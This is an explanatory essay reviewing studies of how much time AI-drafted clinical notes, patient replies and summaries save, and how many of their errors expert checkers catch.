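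The physicians were fast because they mostly kept the AI's wording. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against notes the same physicians wrote from scratch. One physician's edited notes, however, were no closer to the drafts than to the notes written from scratch.

### When does the clock start?

A much larger study found no saving in editing time. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, followed the introduction of an AI scribe in 14 emergency departments of an American health system. The scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note from it. The study compared the notes that 164 clinicians wrote with and without it. Median active editing time was 19.2 minutes with the scribe and 18.4 minutes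 without. The typical difference for a single clinician was about ten seconds, and the data are compatible with anything from a minute saved to a minute and a half lost.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies started timing at different points. Song and colleagues timed the whole note. Kashiouris and colleagues started timing only once a first draft existed, whether the AI or the clinician had written it, so they compared only revision times. Even if an AI draft takes as long to revise as the clinician's own, the clinician doesn't have to write the first draft. The clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with the scribe, or two to three minutes of typing at an ordinary speed.

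But the 18.4 minutes for conventional notes may include some composing. That is a long time to spend only revising an emergency note, and when someone types straight into the record, it is hard to tell from a log where composing ends and revising begins. If the 18.4 minutes do include composing, the scribe saved little time.

The clinicians also chose when to use the scribe, and the median user did so for only 16.2% of notes. Equal editing times could hide a saving if they reserved it for long, complicated conversations, or a loss if they reserved it for simple ones.

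The clearer benefit was that clinicians finished their notes sooner, by 3.4 hours for admitted patients and 6.0 hours for those sent home. Kashiouris and colleagues think that having a draft ready gets people to start earlier. That is useful in an emergency department, where clinicians can end up taking a backlog of notes home, but it doesn't necessarily mean they do less work.

In another observational study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, physicians using an AI scribe spent an average of 173 seconds per patient on documentation during the shift, compared with 254 seconds without one. Adjusted for differences between patients and visits, the saving was 72.6 seconds, or 28%.

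Some published time savings are calculated rather than timed. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving of 35% to 41% at a Melbourne hospital, calculated from word counts. The calculation assumes that a doctor without the scribe would type the whole note at 52 or 65 words a minute, and that a doctor with it would read the draft once at 238 words a minute and then type the changes. It allows no time for thinking about what to write, or for comparing the draft with what happened during the visit, which is most of the work of checking.

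Doctors made 872 additions to the drafts and 271 deletions. In each of the most frequently revised sections of the note, more than three quarters of the additions were information that had come up in the recorded conversation. The scribe had omitted it, so the doctors had to notice that it was missing.

Clinicians' estimates of the time they save can't replace measurements. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes according to logs, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most participants reported saving hours a week. The survey covered all users and asked about work outside clinic hours, which may explain part of the gap.

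Measured time savings can look larger than they are without a comparison group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time per note from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes. Over the same period, non-users at the same organisation went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. Subtracting their improvement reduces the scribe's apparent saving from 30 seconds per note to 12.

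### Trials and large comparisons

A randomised trial avoids much of this trouble because it assigns scribes at random. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 outpatient physicians used Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe for two months. Time spent in notes fell by 9.5% more with Nabla than in the group without a scribe. With DAX the difference was 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Both figures are uncertain enough that Nabla may not be the better product.

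The 9.5% is an average over all of a physician's notes, including those written without the scribe. Nabla's users had it on in 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, the scribe saved about a third of the time spent on their notes (9.5 ÷ 29.5 = 0.32). Given the trial's margin of error, that estimate ranges from 6% to 58%, so it's only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that a small average saving can reflect a fairly large saving per note from a tool that physicians seldom use.

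Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, gave an AI scribe to 66 clinicians in three randomly assigned waves. The clinicians used it for a median of 71% of their notes. Their time in notes fell by about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) per eight-hour day, excluding the most extreme 0.5% of observations, which the conversion to a standard day had distorted. An apparent fall in work outside working hours was no longer statistically significant after a similar correction.

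Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes the largest comparison, a non-randomised study of more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes and 6,770 who did not, at five American institutions. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation, a reduction of 10%. The saving is per eight scheduled hours, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. Total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes, so adopters may have used some of the saved time for other tasks there.

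Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% used it that often. Practice may make people faster, but it is just as possible that frequent users keep using the scribe because it works best for them. In that case, pressing everyone else to use it more would achieve little.

All these figures come from software logs, which can count time when a note is open but nobody is working on it. Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, instead put observers in the consulting rooms of nine experienced scribe users in Singapore. Documentation took 5.3 minutes per patient without the scribe and 4.5 with it, or 15% less. The 4.5 minutes covered waiting for the draft, checking it, editing it and copying it into the record by hand. The whole visit, including paperwork, was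 not measurably shorter with the scribe (13.2 minutes against 13.7). Clinicians using the scribe spent more of the consultation looking at the patient, which may be a better use of the time than a slightly shorter visit.

AI drafts save much more time in simulations than in working hospitals. Song's physicians cut their median time by 54%, and in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated primary care visits, documentation time fell by 69%. In the live studies, the reductions ranged from zero to 28%. One reason is that participants in a simulation use the AI every time, while physicians in practice often leave it off. Another may be that errors in a simulated note have no consequences, whereas a physician who has to sign the note and see the patient again has more reason to check it slowly. If so, the simulations understate how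 long checking takes, and an author publishing an abstract under their own name should expect time savings closer to those in the hospitals.

### Replies to patients

AI drafts of replies to patients' messages save even less time. The clinician has to decide what to advise, so checking a draft means judging the AI's suggestion as well as its account of known facts.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, logged 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital. Clinicians who built on a GPT-4 draft took a median of 153 seconds, against 157 for those who started with a blank reply, a difference well within chance. Those who used the drafts spent less time writing (74 seconds against 88) but more time reading before they began (53 seconds against 34), which offset almost all of the time saved.

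Replies based on drafts were also longer, at 54 words against 34, so clinicians sent more text in the same time. This is a gain if patients wanted longer replies. Nobody asked them, though some may have appreciated a warmer or fuller answer.

The blank replies don't quite measure work without AI, because the software showed clinicians the draft before they chose how to begin. Even those who started afresh had probably glanced at it. Clinicians may also have used mainly the good drafts. A fairer comparison would include clinicians who get no drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study with such a group. Physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages.

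NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a small time saving at a New York health system. Replies that began from an AI draft took a median of 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for those written from scratch. But clinicians started from only 19.4% of the drafts they saw, passing over about four for each one they used. If rejecting a draft takes six seconds, four rejections take 24 seconds, which is as much time as using a draft saved.

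The software made the problem worse by producing a draft for every message. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 80% of the messages received no response, so any time spent reading their drafts was wasted. The simple break-even condition leaves out this time because it assumes the person has already decided to use the AI. When drafts arrive unrequested, the calculation should include it.

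### Estimating the edits instead of the time

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. For each sentence of the clinician's reply, an AI judge looked for matching content in the draft. The study counted content missing from the draft as text to add, and unmatched content in the draft as text to delete.

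The comparison measures recall (R), the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision (P), the share of the draft that belongs in the reply. Seegmiller and colleagues combine them as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either number is low. The best commercial model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 0.43, a precision of 0.20 and a combined score of 0.26. They interpret the combined score as a 26% reduction in the clinician's edits.

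That interpretation leaves out the time spent deleting. By these numbers, a clinician who used Gemini's draft would have 43% less to write than one who started from a blank page, but would first have to find and remove four fifths of the draft. Whether that is faster depends on how long it takes to find the useful fifth, which the score doesn't measure. The score also comes from partly synthetic messages, which the team created so that it could publish them. On real patients' messages, the best training method averaged only 0.14 across three small models.

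When the team treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24, almost the same as Gemini's. Two clinicians can give equally sound advice in replies that barely overlap, so a low score does not mean a bad draft, and a busy clinician might happily send a colleague's version. No clinician edited anything in the study, so it didn't measure how often they would accept a good draft that differed from what they had in mind. In Hazra's experiment, people editing abstracts changed the AI text rather little, which suggests that people often would accept such a draft.

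Some AI drafts leave out questions the clinician needs to ask, so correcting the existing text isn't enough. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Models without special prompting or training asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. A clinician correcting the diet advice may not notice that the question about pregnancy is missing.

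Dartmouth also reports that physicians may take longer to edit a reply than to write it, but the study did not measure time. The team plans to do so in future work. The claim is a reasonable guess, and it fits the slowest group in the Dutch hospital. Clinicians there who started from a draft and discarded nearly all of it took a median of 171 seconds, compared with 157 for a blank reply, although that difference could be chance.

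### Translators and systematic reviewers

Translators have been editing machine drafts for much longer than doctors. In 2010, Plitt and Masselot timed twelve professionals in *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing in a Typical Localisation Context*. On average, the translators completed 74% more words per hour when editing machine translations than when translating from scratch, which cut the time per text by 43%. The saving seems surprisingly large at first, because machine translation was far worse then than it is now.

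Translation suits editing, though, because a translator has to read the original sentence either way and can check each draft sentence against the one beside it. An author who checks an abstract has to compare each sentence with a whole paper, or with a memory of it.

Even with better machine translation, editing does not reliably save time. Terribile (2024), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed 90 million words of commercial work by 879 linguists in 11 language pairs. Editing was usually faster than translating from scratch, but speeds varied so much that Terribile warns against relying on averages. Edit distance was only weakly related to speed, which fits Devatine and Abraham's timings.

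Researchers who write systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, have to copy data such as sample sizes and outcomes out of each paper. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this during six real reviews. In one, a Claude model extracted the data and a person checked it. In the other, people did all of the work. The AI method saved a median of 41 minutes per paper. It also produced slightly fewer errors (9.0% of items against 11.0%) and about as many major errors (2.5% against 2.7%).

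If those rates hold elsewhere, the AI route is better however serious an error is. This is the best result for checking in any of these fields, and it came from people checking data extracted from other researchers' papers. They had no memory of the work, but each item had a definite answer in a document they could open. Missing items were the most common error in both arms, so human extractors leave things out too.

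### What makes a draft quick to edit?

A longer draft replaces more writing but takes longer to read. Song's physicians saved the most time on the most complicated patients, probably because the drafts replaced more writing. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology*, some regular users of a scribe saved time, mainly after short visits. Tim Burdick, a physician on the Dartmouth team, says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, but that longer drafts may contain errors.

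Whether editing is faster seems to depend on whether the draft is longer than the text the person would have written. The Dutch drafts were typically about 50 words long, while clinicians who started from scratch wrote 34. Clinicians who edited drafts therefore had to read, and perhaps cut, sentences they would never have written. People writing abstracts have an advantage because the journal or conference sets a word limit that the AI can follow.

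The share of the draft that needs changing matters more. Burdick guesses that physicians must be able to leave at least 70% of a draft alone before it helps them substantially, and that having to change 75% may take longer than starting again. The reading and typing speeds in the Melbourne calculation allow a rough test. Suppose that a person reads a draft of N words at 238 words a minute and retypes a share s of it at 52. Editing takes the same time as writing when

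N/238 + sN/52 = N/52

which gives s = 1 − 52/238, or about 78%. On these assumptions, editing is faster until the person has to replace more than three quarters of the text, so Burdick's second guess is about right.

But this is the most favourable case for editing, since it includes no time for checking. If comparing the draft with its source halves the reading speed to 119 words a minute, the break-even share falls to 56%. At 60 words a minute, it falls to 13%, and editing a draft that needs more than light repair takes longer than writing one. The formula also assumes that writers compose as fast as they type, so it underestimates how much time a draft saves people who pause over every sentence of an abstract.

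How fast someone can check a draft depends heavily on access to the source. Translators have it beside them, the reviewers had the papers, and an author checking a summary of their own paper can open it. A clinician checking a scribe's note has to compare it with a conversation from memory, unless the software keeps a transcript. In the emergency network, clinicians completed the AI-drafted notes an average of 21 hours after deciding where the patient should go next. By then they must have forgotten some details, and finding nothing wrong with a plausible draft doesn't confirm that it is accurate.

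Finally, an AI draft is more likely to save time if the person wanted one. An author who asks for an AI abstract spends time getting and checking one draft. A clinician whose inbox fills with drafts spends a little time on each, including those for messages that need no answer. Publishers who send authors unrequested summaries to approve would put them in the clinician's position, although a researcher has far fewer papers than a doctor has messages.

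An author who asks for a draft abstract therefore has most of these conditions in their favour: the text is short, the paper is at hand, and they wanted the draft. How much of the draft they can keep is uncertain, since most of Gravel's researchers would not submit the AI's version unedited.

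## What errors do AI summaries contain, and how many do experts catch?

An author who plans to keep most of an AI draft would want to know what errors it is likely to contain. Researchers can estimate the draft's error rate, q in the break-even condition, by comparing AI summaries with their sources. The catch rate, d, is harder to estimate because it requires watching people check texts whose errors the researchers already know.

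### Conclusions broader than the evidence

AI summaries of research often draw conclusions that go further than the study. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models, each summarising an abstract or article from a leading journal. They called a conclusion broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense as if it held generally, or recommended an action. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it drew a broad conclusion and its source did not.

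For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, generated a sentence describing the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That sentence leaves out the dose, the comparison with a placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

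Twenty of the study's 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
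| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |

The study's headline figure of 73% is the difference between 93 for Llama 3.3 and 20 for the abstracts. Asking for accuracy made every model worse except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. Adding "be accurate" to the prompt is therefore no reason for an author to check the result less carefully.

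Peters and Chin-Yee also had some of the models summarise 100 full medical articles, and compared the results with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. They describe the AI summaries as nearly five times as likely to contain a broad conclusion, but that figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which is larger than the ratio of the two rates. If, for example, 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, that odds ratio would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little over twice the rate.

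Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee mostly compared summaries with abstracts, which are among the most cautious writing in science. A paper's discussion section usually draws broader conclusions, and readers expect a summary to tell them what a finding means. Some of the "errors" may therefore be reasonable inferences. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the summaries' broader conclusions were justified.

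Their own breakdown supports Grawitch. For the four older models, under every prompt, the number of summaries that overgeneralised equals the number that changed a result from past to present tense. The count therefore includes a summary in which caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of extra heartbeat, where the abstract had "did not". Hardly anyone would make a worse decision because of that change. Calling a drug safe based on one 26-week trial is much more serious, but both are counted the same way. So the 73% is a poor estimate of q, which covers only material errors.

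The objection matters less for an abstract, where the cautious wording is the right standard. It also doesn't explain the comparison with *Journal Watch*, whose experts were writing summaries too. The experts' conclusions were not measurably broader than the articles', so a summary can evidently be useful to clinicians without going beyond its source.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and current ones may do better. Grawitch had ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's own article using the study's three prompts, and the broad conclusions did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this anecdotal, and one article can't show how often the models overgeneralise. Improvement isn't guaranteed either, since most of the newer models in the study overgeneralised more than the older ones.

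### Journalists check AI answers about the news

The BBC looked for a wider range of errors in a study published in February 2025. It gave four AI assistants access to its website and asked them about the news. Owen (2025) reports for Nieman Lab that BBC journalists who were experts in the topics reviewed the answers. They found significant issues in 51%. According to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*, 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

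The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), including claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no source. Twenty per cent had significant accuracy problems that could materially mislead a reader, and 14% lacked important context.

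Of the answers that cited the journalists' own broadcaster, 15% seriously misrepresented its reporting. This is the result closest to an author checking a summary, because the journalists knew their organisation's coverage, though they had not necessarily written the stories themselves.

An AI drafting an abstract has an easier task than these assistants had, because it is given the one document it needs. The assistants had to find their own sources and often picked outdated ones. When Dutch journalists tested Copilot, one answer named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. Most sourcing problems would not arise with an abstract either, so the accuracy and context figures are the better guide to the errors in one.

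In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, but the share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the second round's organisers had to settle the questions further in advance, so fewer questions concerned fast-moving stories, which are hard for the assistants. On the other hand, the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants.

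The 45% may also be too low. Project teams at the broadcasters rechecked every significant issue that a journalist flagged, which removes false alarms. They had no similar procedure for answers in which a journalist found nothing, so an error that the journalist overlooked would usually not have been counted.

Nobody timed the journalists, but their feedback suggests that fully checking a single answer could take several hours, far longer than most of them would need to write a few paragraphs on a familiar story. Much of the time presumably went on tracing claims to sources that the assistant had cited wrongly or not at all. An author with one familiar paper to consult would need much less time.

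The errors that remain could also harm the broadcasters' reputations. In a BBC survey, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained mistakes. Researchers might likewise lose credibility for errors in AI summaries of their work.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

These studies show what goes wrong in AI text, but not how much of it a busy expert would notice. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with AI-drafted replies to patients. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes, they asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 drafts in a simulated inbox. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

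- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- no recognition of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in a child whose symptoms the draft put down to a stomach bug

According to a digest by the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors, so the catch rate per error was 25% to 35%. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one physician corrected all four and that the average physician missed two thirds of them.

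Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that someone has checked a draft properly.

Afterwards, 90% of the 20 physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% (15 people) said the drafts were safe to use. But 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one reply with a serious error to a patient, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe. An expert's confidence in a tool seems to be a poor substitute for measuring how many errors they miss.

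The experiment was small, and the physicians might have been more careful with a real patient. They all worked from drafts, so there is no way to tell how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing from scratch. Physicians also miss diagnoses like the blood clot and the ketoacidosis without AI, so the drafts may not have caused every miss.

Still, an AI draft is much less attractive if the author catches only a third of its errors. The invented example of an author who saves 41.5 minutes on an abstract assumed a catch rate of one half, which gave a break-even loss of 415 minutes. At a catch rate of one third, the chance that an error remains rises from 0.15 to 0.20, and the break-even loss falls to (60 − 18) / (0.20 − 0.05), or 280 minutes.

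Radiologists are no better at catching AI errors than physicians handling an inbox, even with the evidence in front of them. The review article *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%, compared with about 80% for both groups when it was correct.

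Part of that gap exists because correct suggestions help readers, but even the most experienced readers overruled fewer than half of the wrong ones. This looks like automation bias, although rating a mammogram takes more judgement than comparing a number in an abstract with the same number in a paper.

### Reviewers missed most errors before AI

Experts also miss errors in text that AI didn't write. In 2008, Schroter and colleagues published an experiment in which they added nine major errors to each of three reports of randomised trials and gave them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* instead gives averages from 2.58 to 3.0, with 418 to 522 reviewers for each paper. The reviewers therefore caught 29% to 33% of the errors,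 about the same share as Biro's physicians.

The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the errors were of different kinds and the experimenters chose how hard they would be to spot. Peer reviewers also have less reason to list every fault. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws in a trial can recommend rejection and stop there, so they may have noticed errors that they didn't report. The reviewers also had no correct version of the paper to check against, whereas anyone checking a summary can look at the source.

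Godlee (1998), *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, tested whether hiding authors' names improves reviews. Eight weaknesses were planted in a paper that a journal had accepted, and versions with and without the authors' names were sent to 420 reviewers. Hiding the names did not make the reviews better. Similarly, Hazra's editors did not make more changes to AI abstracts when they knew that AI had written them. Both results suggest that telling people more or less about where a text came from does little to improve how well they check it.

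Peer reviewers are experts who have agreed to look for problems, and they missed most of them even when no AI was involved. This weakens the common argument that AI's mistakes don't matter because an expert will review the output. It also weakens one argument against AI drafts, since the alternative is often a human text that is imperfectly checked too.

### Does polish hide flaws?

AI may make checking harder by making a weak text look finished. *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, by the software company Atlassian, tested this with 903 office workers. Each worker reviewed a proposal to reduce requests to an IT help desk by setting up a self-help website. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by site visits instead of the number of requests. Some workers saw rough notes, some saw a version that AI had polished, and some saw the polished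 version labeled "Status: Early Draft" with a request for feedback.

Readers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely than readers of the rough notes to notice the missing plan, 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure, and 18% less willing to give feedback. The label and the request together removed nearly all of the effect.

Atlassian gives only these relative changes, not the catch rates. A 22% drop could be from 90% to 70% or from 9% to 7%, and the first would matter much more. It also gives no margins of error. A language model sorted the workers' written answers and could have misclassified some.

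Readers of the polished version caught fewer flaws even though they spent 62% more time on their reviews and read 31% more slowly. If most of that time went on reading, the polished version must have been longer, by perhaps 10% to 25%. It also used more business language. The extra text may have made the flaws harder to spot, and a good human editor who shortened the proposal might have made them easier to spot.

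In Atlassian's experiment, people criticised the polished text less even though it took longer to read. This complicates the suggestion from Hazra's experiment that readable prose makes editors less careful. Readers in both experiments may have had the impression that the work was finished. Atlassian found that 37% of readers considered the polished version highly finalised when it was unlabelled, compared with 21% when it was labelled.

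Atlassian sells software in which teams write and share documents, including AI writing features, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The finding that polish hides flaws runs against that interest, which makes it more believable. More caution is warranted about the finding that a short label solves the problem, both because it suits the company very well and because the experiment combined the label with an explicit request for criticism. The request may have caused most of the effect, in which case a label alone would work less well.

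Managers and workers over 45 noticed about as many flaws in the polished version as in the rough one, while entry-level workers and those under 30 noticed far fewer in the polished one. An author checking an abstract probably resembles the managers. But both groups were judging whether someone else's plan made sense, and had no source to compare it with.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

To find fabrications, a checker searches the source for support for each statement in the draft. A short abstract may contain only fifteen statements, which means fifteen searches. To find omissions, the checker has to look in the draft for each important point in the source. A full paper may make hundreds of points, and the checker has to decide which ones are important because searching can't determine that.

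The news studies contain examples of both invention and omission. Perplexity, answering a question about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, attributed an invented quotation to the city council. A reader could have discovered this in a minute by searching the cited article for the words. Copilot, answering a question about the salvage of a sunken yacht, left out a diver's death that had delayed the operation. A reader could confirm every sentence of that answer without learning of the death.

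Some omissions turn a correct number into a misleading one. ChatGPT told Belgian journalists that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. Both numbers are in the source, but the scientists had enough information to study only 29 of the events, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. A checker who looked up the 25 and the 219 might well have missed the omission.

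Overgeneralised conclusions are hard to catch for the same reason. Dulaglutide did improve blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes, so the paper supports the sentence in Llama's summary, but the sentence leaves out the limit on that finding. A checker who asks only whether the source supports the sentence may approve it too quickly, and should also look for anything in the source that restricts it.

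The experimental evidence also suggests, though weakly, that omissions are harder to catch than false statements. In Biro's experiment, only five of the 20 physicians noticed that the draft had overlooked the child's ketoacidosis, and no error was caught less often. But at most seven noticed any of the other errors, including the misspelt drug, so the difference is tiny. In Atlassian's experiment, polish reduced detection of the missing plan more than detection of the wrong measure, but there was only one flaw of each kind. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* mentions a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Such deficiencies are mostly omissions, and Schroter's reviewers found a larger share of planted errors.

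By contrast, five of the six emergency physicians in Song's study removed the invented splint from their notes. This suggests that experts can be good at spotting concrete details that don't belong, though a single fabrication is weak evidence.

### Why most studies can't give a catch rate

A study can't measure what share of errors checkers catch if it records only the ones they found. The researchers in Gravel's experiment reported 13 factual errors in the AI versions. They caught every error if there were only 13, but if there were 39, they caught a third and did no better than Biro's physicians.

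Researchers who plant errors in a summary know how many there are to find. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model would make. An author would learn little about missing caveats from a study that planted only misspelt names.

An independent audit can measure how many of the errors already in the drafts checkers catch. An auditor with plenty of time and the full source checks the same drafts, and the experimenters compare the auditor's list of errors with the checkers'. The auditor will miss errors too, so the comparison overstates the share that the checkers catch.

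Two checkers who work separately can roughly estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first checker found six of the second's ten, so the first checker's estimated catch rate is 60% and the estimated total is 12 / 0.6 = 20 errors. Together they found 16, so about four probably remain. The estimate assumes that when one checker misses an error, the other is no more likely to miss it too. This is doubtful for omissions, because a missing caveat is easy for everyone to overlook, so the real catch rate is probably lower than 60%.

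Without any of these methods, people sometimes count how many drafts go out unedited instead. Biro's figure of 35% to 45% is alarming because every one of those drafts contained a serious error. Hospitals can calculate a similar share from their own records of AI-drafted notes and replies, but it means much less because they don't know which drafts were faulty.

To see why, suppose that five drafts in 100 contain a material error. A clinician who corrects all five errors and leaves the style alone will send 95 drafts unedited. One who catches a third of the errors will send about 98, and one who never reads the drafts will send 100. The best and worst checkers differ by only five drafts, and differences in how much clinicians edit for style could easily hide that gap. For example, a careless clinician who often adds a friendly greeting would seem more diligent than a careful one who corrects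 only errors.

As drafts improve, the share left unedited becomes a worse measure of how carefully people check them. An analyst who thoroughly checked the faultless briefs in Lijo's experiment would have had nothing to correct. A hospital that set a target for editing would push clinicians to change good notes, which takes time and could introduce new mistakes.

Time records can occasionally prove that a clinician didn't read a note before signing it. At the reading speed in the Melbourne calculation, a 200-word note takes about 50 seconds to read, so a clinician who opened it for only four seconds didn't read it. Two minutes would be long enough, but wouldn't prove that the clinician checked the note, because they may have spent the time comparing it with everything they remembered of the visit or answering the phone.

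## Does knowing the work well make its author a better checker?

In the experiments that counted serious errors, physicians and peer reviewers caught about a third, but none of them were checking a summary of their own work. Unlike them, an author can compare a claim with what they remember instead of searching the paper for it, and already knows which caveats matter.

Williams-Hoffman, for example, already knew that her study rested on 51 measurements, not three. An outsider would have had to work that out from the methods. Times Higher Education reports that her team took 11 seabed samples from three locations, split ten of them into 50 smaller batches and analysed the eleventh as a control.

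But the same knowledge could make an author a worse checker. People who know what a text should say partly predict it as they read, so they may fill in a missing word or caveat without noticing. Psychologists have studied this by having people proofread familiar text and by asking them questions that contain a false detail.

### Proofreading familiar text

Familiarity with a text helped people proofread it in the first experiments. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) describes a 1983 study by Levy in which people marked the spelling mistakes in short passages. Those who had first read correct versions of the passages several times worked faster and caught about 10% more mistakes than those who had not.

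Levy and Begin (1984), in *Proofreading familiar text*, tested whether readers of familiar text were just scanning for odd strings of letters, such as "ahout" for "about", without taking in the sentences. They concluded that the readers still processed the meaning, but more efficiently. Burgoyne also describes a 1986 experiment in which familiarity helped even when the mistakes were real words, such as "sale" for "sail" and "major" for "mayor".

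People may be worse at finding errors in text they wrote themselves. In an experiment Daneman and Stainton published in 1993, students spent half an hour writing an essay about student life. After a short break, they looked for errors that the experimenters had added, such as "student like" for "student life". Some students checked their own essay. Others checked someone else's, either for the first time or after reading a correct version three times. Burgoyne reports that students checking their own essays caught 20% fewer errors than those checking a familiar essay by someone else, and that this second group caught 7% more than those checking an unfamiliar one. Together, these figures mean that students checking their own essays caught 13% or 14% fewer errors than those checking an unfamiliar essay.

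Daneman and Stainton's explanation is that the writers knew their essays so well that they read a word here and there and filled in the rest from memory. When other students waited two weeks before proofreading, they did as well on their own essays as on a familiar essay by someone else. So the problem seems to be a fresh memory of the wording, which fades, rather than authorship.

Even the original effect is uncertain. Burgoyne tracked students' eye movements in two further experiments and found no clear disadvantage for writers. One possible reason is that the students in the first of these knew their essays well, but not well enough to stop reading them properly. The 20% figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting how many errors an author will miss.

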